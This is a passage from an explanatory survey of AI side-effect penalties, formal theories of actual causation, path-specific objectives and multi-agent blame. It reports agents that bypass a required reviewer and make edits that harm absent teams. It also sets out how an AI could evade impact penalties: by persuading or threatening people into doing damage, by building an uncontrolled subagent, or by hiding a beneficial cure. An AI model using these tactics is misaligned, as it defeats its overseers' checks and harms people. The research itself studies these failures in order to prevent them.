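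One remedy is to measure the combined harm before setting each agent's penalty. Rustagi and Saisubramanian did this in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) for robots that are harmless alone but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it at once. A central monitor calculates a joint penalty for all the robots' plans. If the penalty exceeds a set tolerance, the monitor divides it among the robots, giving larger shares to those that could have done more to reduce it.

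In a test with two real robots, 40% of states were harmful with no penalty, 39% with penalties based on each robot's individual difference, and 10% with this method. The version that reached 10% had also learned to predict penalties in new situations, so the improvement can't be attributed to the division alone. In simulation, however, a version without that learning also did better.

The simulated penalty grew with the logarithm of the number of robots, which may help explain the result. With the constants set to 1, ten robots in a corridor produce a penalty of 2.40 and nine produce 2.30. Removing one robot lowers the penalty by only about 4%, and ten individual penalties of that size add up to about 40% of the joint one.

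### Favours that harm an absent team

In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026), two language-model agents work on separate tasks in a shared code repository. One, the requester, needs a change to a file that only the other, the owner, can edit. The rules require the requester to go through a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding after two warm-up tasks. The owner can still make the change as a favour, but gets no reward for it. Other teams, which are absent, also depend on the owner's files.

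Half of the ten remaining tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a more careful one does not. For example, the owner can break the service by raising a page limit from 100 to 1,000 for every service, or avoid this by adding a separate limit for the requester. Across four models, agents did favours in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks caused harm. Gemini's rate reached 75%, while Claude's never exceeded 1.4%.

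The researchers then tried to reduce the harm, using a GPT model on 200 trap tasks per condition. Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for every test that failed for an absent team. Under causal feedback, the agents lost no points but learned which edit had broken the tests on the previous task. The researchers found that edit by undoing it alone and checking whether the tests passed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

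| Condition | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Requester succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Causal feedback | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours. It also made the agents somewhat less helpful, and in one case the owner endorsed a safe change but never made it. Causal feedback prevented almost as much harm, and the requester succeeded more often. Agents in the penalty condition also saw a running record of their losses, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of penalties from the effect of information.

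Each of these favours required both a request and the owner's compliance. The requester could not edit the file, and it found a way to finish without a favour in only 12 of 4,000 tasks in the main experiment. The owner did not need the change for its own work, and it never made one without seeing a request. About half the time, the request was addressed to the reviewer and the owner read it in the shared channel. This explains why telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% of tasks to 61%, while telling them to make only the changes their own tasks needed eliminated favours. Under the second instruction, the requester completed none of its tasks.

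Causal feedback identifies only the agent that wrote the harmful edit, not the agent that requested it. The penalty applies in full to both agents, which gives the requester a reason to ask for a safer change. In four of the six matched examples that Choudhury and colleagues describe, the requester proposed a safer change when the penalty was in force, and the owner made it.

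## Formal definitions of an actual cause

Philosophers have been trying for about fifty years to repair the but-for test, which produces the zeros in impact penalties. They want to define an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion, as opposed to a general tendency such as smoking's tendency to cause cancer. Most proposals still require a cause to make a difference to the outcome, but they change the situation in which it has to make that difference. The preempted archive case is a good test of these proposals because most people would say that the AI caused the loss and the colleague did not.

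### Chains of dependence

*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) defines causation using chains of but-for dependence. One event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. A causal chain is a series of actual events in which each depends on the one before. An event causes an outcome if a causal chain leads from that event to the outcome, even if the outcome does not depend on that event directly.

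Tracing causes through chains of dependence handles early preemption. Suppose the AI queues the deletion at step 2, the colleague notices and drops the plan to delete the archive, and the AI's command runs at step 3. The loss does not depend on the queueing, because the colleague would have deleted the archive if the AI had not queued the command. But the command would not have run without the queueing, and if it had failed at step 3, the archive would have survived, because the colleague had already dropped the plan. These two links make the AI's act a cause, and no such chain connects the colleague's abandoned plan to the loss. The second link relies on Lewis's ban on backtracking. If we reasoned that the command could have failed only if the AI had never queued it, the colleague would have carried out the plan and the chain would break.

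The definition fails in cases of late preemption. If the colleague knows nothing of the AI's plans, the colleague would delete the archive at step 5 if the AI's command failed at step 3. The loss therefore doesn't depend on the command, or on anything else that happens between the AI's decision and the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about Suzy's rock in mid-air. The definition also fails in cases of symmetric overdetermination, because the colleague's simultaneous command would delete the archive whichever stage of the AI's deletion failed. This troubled Lewis less, because he had set such cases aside.

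In 1986 Lewis cautiously endorsed a fix called quasi-dependence. If the same command ran in the same way at step 3 but there were no colleague, the loss would depend on the command. Lewis let that dependence substitute for the dependence missing from the actual case.

Chains also produce some odd causes. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on. The boulder causes the ducking, and the ducking lets the hiker keep walking, so the chain makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's walking on. Lewis accepted this conclusion, but other philosophers treat the example as a counterexample.

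### Holding other events at their actual values

The Halpern–Pearl definition, which Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl from 2001, uses structural causal models instead of chains. It has three versions. The simplest is the modified version, from Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. An act, or a combination of acts, is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

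1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that the outcome would not have happened if the act had been different and those variables had kept their actual values.
3. The candidate is minimal, so if it combines several acts, no smaller selection of them meets condition 2.

If the set in condition 2 is empty, that condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is still a cause. Condition 3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

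For the rock-throwing story, let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their rocks hit the bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters:

- SH = ST
- BH = BT × (1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Both children throw, so SH is 1, BH is 0 and BS is 1. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so we can hold BH at 0. If we then change ST to 0, SH becomes 0 and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. If we instead change BT to 0, Suzy's rock still hits, and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values. Billy's throw is therefore not a cause, and the two throws together fail condition 3.

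The preempted archive case has the same equations with different letters. We hold Y at 0, because the colleague's command did not remove the archive, and change A to 0. Neither command then removes the archive, so the AI's deletion is a cause. The colleague's plan is not a cause. In the joint case, each approval is a cause because each passes the but-for test.

The result is different in the overdetermined case, where L = max(A, C). Changing A to 0 leaves L at 1, whether or not C is held at its actual value of 1. Only changing both A and C to 0 saves the archive. The cause is therefore the pair of deletions, and each deletion is part of a cause.

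Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions count each deletion as a cause by itself, because they also allow the other variables to take values they did not actually have. If the colleague had held off, the loss would depend on the AI's deletion. The same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause, since we could imagine that Suzy did not throw. The earlier versions therefore also require that the outcome still follow from the act in the imagined situation, even after some variables return to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition, because if Suzy does not throw and BH returns to 0, the bottle survives.

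Even with this condition, the earlier versions count too many things as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a candidate beats a rival by 17 votes to 2. If the ballot also includes a third candidate who gets no votes, the earlier versions count the rival's two supporters as causes of the victory. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, making the score 9–2–8, one of the rival's supporters could have forced a tie by also switching to the third candidate. The modified version excludes the rival's supporters because eight of the winner's supporters could have reversed the result by switching to the rival, so a set that adds one of the rival's supporters to those eight is larger than it needs to be.

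The difference between a cause and part of a cause matters because it lets the modified version distinguish the overdetermined case from the joint case, which the earlier versions don't do.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test for tort law. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. The set would not be sufficient without the condition, but the outcome might still have occurred without it.

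*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) expresses the test in structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if fixing them guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. In the overdetermined case, A = 1 is sufficient by itself, so the AI's deletion is a cause, and so is the colleague's. In the joint case, the two approvals are sufficient only together, so both are causes.

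The preempted case needs a chain because the AI's act leads to the loss through X. A = 1 is sufficient for X = 1, and X = 1 is sufficient for the loss. No chain starts from the colleague's plan, because Y is 0 whether or not there was a plan. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* applies the test to two factories run by automated agents, one making speakers and the other medicines, either of which could pollute a lake enough to leave a village without water. The speaker factory's production is the cause if it starts first, but both factories' production counts as a cause if they start at the same moment.

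These chains create a problem when the AI does nothing and the colleague deletes the archive at step 5. The archive is there for the colleague's command to destroy only because the AI did not act (X = 0). The NESS test therefore counts the AI's inaction as a cause of the loss. Beckers calls it unacceptable that, in the matching case, Suzy's not throwing would be a cause of the bottle's shattering.

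Beckers's counterfactual version of NESS also requires that the act cause the outcome along some path of variables, and that at least one alternative to the act would not have caused the same outcome along that path or any part of it. When the AI deletes the archive, the path runs through X. If the AI had held off, its inaction would have caused the loss along a longer path, through X and then Y, so the deletion meets the requirement. When the AI does nothing, the actual path is the longer one. Deleting the archive would have caused the loss through X, which is part of that path, so the inaction does not meet the requirement. The requirement also rules out the boulder as a cause of the hiker's walking on.

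Beckers also presents a set of equations for which the Halpern–Pearl and NESS approaches give different results. They fit a story in which a manager can send a clean-up request to either the AI or the colleague. The AI is set to delete the archive if asked, but the manager asks the colleague, who deletes it. The AI's setting is not a cause under either NESS version, because the colleague's deletion was sufficient without it. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl version, the setting is part of a cause together with the manager's choice, because the archive would have survived only if both had been different and the request had gone to an AI that refused it.

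| Case | But-for test | Modified Halpern–Pearl | NESS | Counterfactual NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermined | Neither | Each is part of a cause | Both | Both |
| Preempted | Neither | AI | AI | AI |
| Joint | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| AI does nothing, colleague deletes | Colleague | Colleague | Both | Colleague |
| AI ready but not asked, colleague deletes | Colleague | Colleague; AI's readiness is part of a cause | Colleague | Colleague |

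Counterfactual NESS gives the most natural answers in these five cases, and Beckers recommends it in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* for deciding what an AI is responsible for. But five cases are not many, and Halpern concedes that no argument is likely to prove any definition right.

### Degrees of responsibility

All these definitions give yes-or-no answers, so they treat a voter in a landslide and a voter in a close election alike. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number. Let k be the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the act. The degree of responsibility is

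1 / (k + 1)

and it is 0 if the act is not a cause.

If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have reversed the result by switching. No other vote has to change first, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before a given supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, it is 1/501.

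Each agent's degree is 1 in the joint archive case and 1/2 in the overdetermined case, because there the other agent's act must change before the agent's own act makes a difference. The degree also changes less abruptly than a but-for score. When an archive needs ten approvals, an eleventh lowers each approver's but-for score from 100 to 0, but their degree only from 1 to 1/2.

The degrees are not shares of the outcome. They add up to 6 in the close election and to 11/6 in the landslide.

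In the preempted case, the colleague's degree of responsibility is 0, but the AI's could be 1 or 1/2. If we hold Y at its actual value of 0, the loss depends on the AI without any other variable being changed, so the AI's degree is 1. But we then have to imagine that the colleague runs the command on an intact archive and the archive survives. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with Billy, whose accurate throw would have to miss. If we exclude such situations, we have to imagine a colleague who never planned the deletion, which is one change, so the AI's degree is 1/2. It is also 1/2 if we count variables held fixed as well as variables changed. A degree of 1 seems a better measure of what the AI caused. A degree of 1/2 would mean that the AI was less responsible because someone else was ready to delete the archive, even though that person did nothing to it.

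Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected, given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

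If the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the colleague will delete the archive at the same moment, its degree of blame for deleting it is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. An impact penalty averaged over the same forecast would be 10 out of 100. Neither number reflects the agent's intentions, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out.

### Verdicts that depend on the model

A modeller can change the verdict on the two simultaneous deletions without changing the facts. Suppose we add a variable that is 1 if only the colleague deletes the archive, and the archive is lost if the AI deletes it or this variable is 1. The archive is still lost in exactly the same circumstances. But if we hold the new variable at its actual value of 0 and change A to 0, the archive survives. So the AI's deletion is now a cause, and the colleague's is no longer even part of one. These are the same equations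 as in the preempted case. Adding a variable for deletion by the AI alone instead would reverse the verdict, and adding both variables, along with one for deletion by both agents, would make each deletion a cause.

Halpern gives this example with lightning and an arsonist's match. He defends the result by arguing that the choice of variables shows which details the modeller cares about. That defence is harder to accept when the modeller is a party to the dispute. A company whose AI deleted the archive could choose the variable that clears it, and the other side could not point to a factual error in the model.

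Whether an act is part of a cause can also depend on the options available to other agents. In Dyrkolbotn's poisoning example, Jane gave half a dose and Julie gave a whole one. Under the modified version, Jane's act is part of a cause if Julie could not have given less than half a dose, but not if Julie could have given nothing. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why the status of Jane's act should depend on what Julie might have done.

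Halpern has a similar example, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified version, only the first company is a cause, although the law would typically count the second as a contributor. Halpern responds by relying on the degree of blame, since the second company probably did not know how much the first would dump. This helps assign blame but does not explain why the second company's pollution was not part of the cause.

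### What is normal

Two situations can have the same equations and still seem to call for different verdicts. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin decides not to add the poison. The victim survives if the assassin holds off or the bodyguard adds the antidote. The equation is an OR, as in the overdetermined archive case, and both conditions hold, just as both agents deleted the archive. Yet most people would say the antidote did not cause the victim to survive. If the equations alone settle causation and each deletion was part of the cause of the archive's loss, then the antidote was part of the cause of the victim's survival. Likewise, an AI that locked a folder nobody intended to touch would be part of the cause of the folder's survival.

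Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". The proposed addition is normality. In the version Halpern developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, an imagined situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. This rules out the antidote as part of a cause, because we would have to imagine that the assassin poisons the coffee, which is not at least as normal as holding off. The two deletions can still be a cause, because we only have to imagine that neither agent deletes the archive, which is normal.

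Halpern also uses normality in a variant where the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. Every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition makes the antidote a cause of survival here because, with the poison held fixed, the victim would die without the antidote. But the assassin would not have added poison without the antidote, so Halpern excludes the situation with poison and no antidote as abnormal.

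This exclusion seems to threaten the verdict that Suzy's throw is a cause. Under the modified version, her throw is a cause only because we can imagine that she does not throw and Billy's accurate throw still fails to hit the bottle. That looks about as abnormal as an assassin adding poison for no reason. The problem does not arise under the earlier versions, where we can instead imagine that Billy does not throw. A defender of the modified version needs a way to exclude the situation with the assassin and keep the one in which Billy's throw fails.

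Whether normality belongs in a definition of causation at all is also open to question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments finding that people's causal judgements depend on context. But "normal" can mean usual or proper, and if it means proper, the definition brings a judgement about who behaved badly into what Wright thought should be a factual question. Lewis wanted to define causes before anyone singled out the abnormal or blameworthy ones by what he called "principles of invidious discrimination".

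### Orders that outrank other orders

Trumping cases, which Jonathan Schaffer introduced, are hard for Lewis's theory to handle. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. They obey the more senior officer, so the major's order seems to be the cause. The same could happen with an AI agent that receives identical instructions from its operator and a user, and always follows the operator when the two conflict.

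Nothing interrupts the sergeant's order on its way to the soldiers. If the major had been silent, the same process would have led them to advance, so quasi-dependence wrongly counts the sergeant's order as a cause. Partly for this reason, Lewis proposed a new theory in 2000, based on whether small changes to one event would affect whether, when or how another happens. A different order from the major would have changed what the soldiers did, but a different order from the sergeant would not. However, this theory counts too many events as causes. If rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, the theory counts the rain as a cause of the fire because it affects when the fire happens.

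The Halpern–Pearl definition can give the right answer if the model includes enough possible orders, even ones that nobody gave. If the major and the sergeant can each only shout "Advance!" or stay silent, the equation is an OR, and each order is part of a cause. If they can also order a retreat, only the major's order is a cause, because changing it to "Retreat!" stops the advance and changing the sergeant's does not.

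### The cost of finding a cause

Checking condition 2 by brute force means trying every set of variables that we might hold fixed. With 30 other variables, there are about a billion sets. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single act is a cause under the modified version is NP-complete, so no known method can always do it quickly for large models. Deciding this under the earlier versions is even harder in general.

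*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* replaces the exhaustive search with random sampling. Its method, probabilistic causal impact, draws sets of variables to hold fixed. For each set, it estimates whether the outcome would change if the candidate cause changed, and whether it would persist if the candidate stayed the same. The method averages these estimates into a graded score, and it also works when the equations involve chance.

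The main example is a bank that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else without looking. Alice has bad credit, and the bank rejects her. If she had been a man, the bank would have seen her score and still rejected her. If her score had been better, the bank would still have rejected her without looking at it, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. But if we hold fixed that she did not fail a credit check and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is the actual cause. The sampling method incorrectly ranked her credit above her gender when it held nothing fixed, but ranked her gender higher when it held some facts fixed.

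The method agreed with the exact definition in all ten checks on a test model that included overdetermination and preemption, and it also worked on models too large for an exact search within an hour of computing time. Because it averages, the method can give a higher score to a dropped match that starts a fire at the nearest fuel pump than to one that sets a squirrel's tail alight and starts the fire only because the squirrel runs to the pump. The researchers welcome this distinction, since a yes-or-no definition treats the two matches alike.

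Sampling can miss a cause if the act counts as one under only a few sets of held variables, and in the worst case finding those sets takes as long as the exhaustive search. The analyst also chooses how likely each set is to be drawn, which is another modelling choice that affects the score. The method also requires a causal model that can simulate what would have happened. In the archive case, the analyst would have to forecast the colleague's behaviour, as with an impact penalty, and nobody can check that forecast afterwards.

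## Separating an AI's direct effects from effects through people's responses

Definitions of actual cause hold some events fixed to test whether an act mattered. The same technique can separate the ways one act affects an outcome. When an AI's act changes what a person does next, the effect through that person can be larger than the act's direct effect or opposite to it.

Suppose some files in the archive, worth 20, are corrupted, and the owners will lose them unless the AI repairs them. A colleague normally backs up the newest files, worth 50, every Friday. This Friday the colleague sees the AI at work on the archive, assumes it is also making a backup, and skips the usual one. That night the disk with the newest files fails. The repaired files are on another disk and survive.

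Let A be 1 if the AI repairs the files and 0 if not, let H be 1 if the colleague makes the backup and 0 if not, and let L now be the size of the loss:

- H = 1 − A
- L = 20 × (1 − A) + 50 × (1 − H)

Write L(a, h) for the loss when A is a and H is h, and H(a) for what the colleague does when A is a. Then:

- Total effect: L(1, H(1)) − L(0, H(0)) = 50 − 20 = 30
- Direct effect: L(1, H(0)) − L(0, H(0)) = 0 − 20 = −20
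- Effect through the colleague: L(0, H(1)) − L(0, H(0)) = 70 − 20 = 50

The repair itself saved 20, but the colleague's reaction to it cost 50.

The last two formulas combine parts of different scenarios. For the direct effect, we imagine that the AI repairs the files while the colleague behaves as if it had not. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) give the example of a lecturer who can put a lecture online, which affects both attendance and test results. To isolate the effect through attendance, they consider what the test results would be if the lecture stayed offline but as many students attended as would have if it were online.

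Pearl generalised this in 2001 to models with any number of variables. We choose some of the causal arrows in the model and let the act's influence pass only along those, while every other arrow transmits the value it would have transmitted without the act. The resulting change in the outcome is the path-specific effect.

The parts do not always add up to the total. Suppose the repaired files are on the failing disk as well, and the backup would have covered them. The loss with the repair and without the backup is then 70, so the total effect is 50. The direct effect is still −20 and the effect through the colleague is still 50, which makes 30. The repair saves files only if the colleague makes the backup, and measuring each route alone misses this. The parts add up if we measure one route alone and then the other with the first change already made:

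| Order of measurement | Direct effect | Effect through the colleague | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route alone | −20 | 50 | 30 |
| Repair first, then the colleague's response | −20 | 70 | 50 |
| Colleague's response first, then the repair | 0 | 50 | 50 |

We can't tell from any fact about the disk or the colleague which of the last two rows is right. The AI gets credit in one row for a repair that would have helped if the colleague had behaved as usual, and gets none in the other because the repair saved nothing.

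### Leaving people's reactions out of the penalty

An impact penalty that compares the world with one in which the AI did nothing is based on the AI's total effect, so it also penalizes the AI for whatever people freely decide to do in response to its actions. Under such a penalty, an AI that found a cure for a disease might keep it secret, because patients who took the cure would change the world a great deal. Or it might publish the cure but restrict what people could do with it.

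One repair is to hold people's responses fixed. For a single choice, the comparison world is one in which the AI does nothing but the colleague reacts as if it had acted:

L(1, H(1)) − L(0, H(1))

In the first version of the backup example, this is 50 − 70 = −20, so the AI gets no penalty for the skipped backup. The formula also helps with preemption. In the archive case, it holds the colleague's inaction at step 5 fixed, so the AI gets the full penalty of 100 for its deletion at step 3. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition similarly counts that deletion as a cause. The AI still gets no penalty when two deletions happen simultaneously.

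The single comparison fails when the AI's act changes what the colleague can do. Suppose the AI moves the archive into a folder that the colleague can edit, and the colleague then decides to delete it. In the comparison world, the archive never moved, so the colleague's command fails and the archive remains. The AI therefore receives a penalty of 100 for the colleague's decision.

We therefore have to compare, at each step, the AI stopping just after it with the AI stopping just before it, and have the colleague act the same way up to that point in both versions. At step 1, the only difference is where the archive is. At step 2, when the colleague deletes the archive, the AI has already moved it in both versions and it disappears in both, so only the move counts against the AI. An effect should also count only if it occurs when the AI carries out its whole plan. Otherwise, an AI that took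 the archive offline for maintenance and restored it a minute later would be penalized for a permanent outage that never happened.

A serious drawback of step-by-step comparison is that the AI can get people to do the damage, because the penalty does not count their reactions. It can persuade the colleague that the archive is worthless, or threaten the colleague, and incur no penalty for the deletion that follows. If the penalty did count people's reactions, the AI would instead have a reason to control people so that they do not react.

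The stepwise baseline with rollouts is a compromise because it penalizes the AI for a predictable reaction only at the moment the AI provokes it. The AI then has no reason to interfere once people have started to react, but it has a reason to prefer acts that people will react to less. It could reduce their reactions by avoiding undue influence or by limiting their options in advance.

Rollouts catch delayed effects only if the AI's model can predict what each step will lead to. Adding the archive to a queue for an overnight job is harmless if the job compresses files and disastrous if it erases them. An effect too complicated for the model to predict adds no penalty, so the AI has an incentive to act through long chains of events that the model cannot predict, which are likely to include chains that run through people's decisions.

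### Building another agent to do it

The AI can also avoid the penalty by working through a machine. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot on a grid whose task is to reach a blue button. The penalty is the change in how quickly the robot could reach a red button if it tried, which is a simple version of attainable utility. The robot can assemble a second robot, the subagent, from nearby parts.

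With the stepwise inaction baseline, the plan works like this:

1. The robot builds the subagent and programs it to do nothing for two turns and whatever it likes after that.
2. The robot could still walk straight to the red button during those two turns, so building and starting the subagent changes nothing that the penalty measures.
3. From then on the robot does nothing. Its action is the same as the baseline action, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does.

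Rollouts make the trick harder but do not always prevent it. The robot can program the subagent to protect the robot's access to the red button as long as the robot behaves as the rollouts assume, and to act freely otherwise. If the rollouts assume that the robot does nothing, the subagent never becomes entirely free, because the robot is in fact doing nothing.

Under the inaction baseline, the subagent can take a short cut past the red button that would bring a penalty if the robot took it. The subagent's short cut avoids the penalty only if the robot cannot give it orders. If the robot could shout "go south" at the right moment, the subagent's position would increase the robot's own power to reach the button, and the robot would be penalized for the increase. The robot avoids this by giving up control of the subagent. A penalty for losing power works better against this trick, because a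 robot that gives the subagent its only pair of legs can no longer reach the red button itself and is penalized for that loss.

The post concludes that the subagent is not essential. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own options, for example by making itself unable to turn towards the red button as it passes.

The same applies to delegating work to people. If an AI hands the archive to an administrator who takes no orders from it, the AI has less power over the archive. A penalty on the AI's power would count the handover as a reduction in that power, even if the AI chose that administrator because they were certain to delete the files.

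### Removing the reason to influence people

Another approach changes what the AI gains from people's responses. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily damage it. Their example is a person's political beliefs. Designers would struggle to say which beliefs a recommendation system should encourage, and would rather it had no reason to encourage any.

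A path-specific objective rewards the AI only for effects that do not pass through the delicate state. The AI calculates an action's reward as if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action. In the backup example, designers could treat the colleague's habits as delicate. The AI would then evaluate the repair as if the colleague would make the backup as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the path, and the agent can get past only by pushing them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates every reward as if the person were still on the path, so it assigns the short way no value and takes the long way.

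Farquhar and colleagues then made the agent take a random action 10% of the time. Sometimes a random action pushed the person into the river, and the agent then deliberately took the short way. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. They consider this behavior desirable in many cases, because the agent adapts to changes without deliberately causing them. But the agent also has no reason to help the person out of the river.

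Carey and colleagues give the underlying definition. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if, under every optimal policy, there is some situation in which its expected reward would change if that variable alone responded to a different decision. This is the same kind of effect as the one through the colleague, with the reward as the outcome. A control incentive is possible only if the causal model contains a chain of arrows from the decision to the variable and on to the reward. Designers usually can't remove the first part of the chain, because the posts a recommendation system selects will affect its users' opinions. They can remove the second part by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the users' original opinions.

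An agent can still influence something after its incentive to do so is removed. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives from impact incentives. An agent has an instrumental control incentive when it can gain by influencing something. It has an impact incentive when its pursuit of reward leads it to influence something, even if only as a side effect.

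Farquhar and colleagues measured the difference in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful, which favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. The researchers then recalculated the scores used in selection as if users' preferences had not responded to the recommendations, estimating those preferences in three ways. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics.

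The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is "stable", which Farquhar and colleagues use to mean that side effects are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since these beliefs already withstand influence from many directions, but they say stability seems hard to prove. An AI that isn't trying to change a user's politics might still radicalise that user by recommending the article they would find most interesting.

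Carey and colleagues also warn about proxies, which are variables that carry much the same information as an excluded one. Suppose an AI earns reward when a colleague approves its clean-up plans, and designers exclude changes in the colleague's opinion of the archive from the calculation. The calculation still includes the colleague's weekly to-do list, which changes whenever the opinion does. If the AI has only seen the two change together, it cannot tell which leads to approval. It may attribute the approvals to the to-do list, and its calculation would then still reward the same persuasion.

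The calculation also requires knowledge that experiments generally cannot provide. Over several steps, the AI's action changes the state of the world, which affects both the person and the reward. To measure only the permitted route, an experimenter would need the same state to affect the reward as if the AI had acted and the person as if the AI had not acted. A simulator can do this, but outside a simulator, designers have to make assumptions about how people would have behaved.

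### Dividing an effect among agents and their surroundings

Path-specific effects become harder to interpret when several agents keep responding to one another. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician who can override them. Suppose the patient dies, and a different recommendation would probably have prevented this. That could be because the other treatment was better, or because it was so obviously bad that the clinician would have overridden it with one that worked. The total effect is the same in both cases, but only the first explanation counts against the AI's judgement.

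To measure the effect through the clinician, Triantafyllou and colleagues use three worlds:

1. In the first, the AI makes the alternative recommendation and everyone responds naturally.
2. The second is what actually happened.
3. In the third, the AI makes its actual recommendations throughout, but the clinician takes the actions from the first world.

The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the third world and the second. Path-specific effects compare only two worlds, which can give odd results. For example, suppose a clinician ignores the AI's advice and takes over whenever the patient's condition is critical. If the AI's influence on the patient is blocked, the path-specific effect is always zero, because the patient's condition never changes and the clinician has nothing new to react to. In the three-world version, the clinician responds to the condition that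 the alternative treatment would have produced.

Ordinary data do not determine these effects, because they show only what happened. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the chance factors behind each variable are independent of one another. They also assume noise monotonicity, which means that each variable's possible values have an order and a higher draw of chance never moves the variable down that order, whatever the circumstances. Under these two assumptions, the data determine the effects. But any such system has a model that satisfies noise monotonicity and fits the data perfectly, so no one can show from observation alone that the assumption is false. The analyst also has to choose the order. In a test with six agents moving through a network, where the researchers knew the right answers, a wrong order could make the estimates much worse.

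Their sepsis tests used simulated runs in which treatment failed. They selected 9,197 alternative AI actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The average effect through the clinician fell as the clinician's trust in the AI rose, and reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. The path-specific version stayed above zero even then, which would mean attributing part of the outcome to a clinician who did nothing. At a moderately high trust level (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1), nearly 40% of the selected actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. An auditor who looked only at total effects would have attributed those results to the AI's choice of treatment.

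Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action. They prove that

total effect = effect through all agents' later actions − reverse effect through the environment

where the reverse effect is the change in outcome if the agents go on responding to the new action but the environment responds to the old one. This corresponds to the last row of the table for the backup example, with the people's responses measured first. The other order would also add up, and could give different shares.

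In the paper's main example, treatment fails after a clinician accepts the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10. If the clinician had overridden it and given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the estimated chance of success would have been 82%. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 come from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and 44.6 come from the direct change in the patient's condition.

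The method then divides the 0.374 between the two agents using the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could be included. Measuring the effect through each agent separately does not work, because in the sepsis tests the two separate effects differed from the joint one by up to 95%. The AI gets the larger part of the 0.374. The method divides the environment's part according to how much knowing each later state would reduce uncertainty about the effect. In the example, almost all of that part goes to the patient's condition at step 13.

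Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to assign blame. The clinician should perhaps have foreseen how the treatment would affect the patient, but not how the AI would respond, especially if they had never worked with this version of it. The clinician would then receive 73.5% of the blame for the action instead of all of it. This is the share of the total effect that came through the environment (54.4%) and the clinician's own later actions (about 19%). The remaining 26.5% came through the AI's later recommendations.

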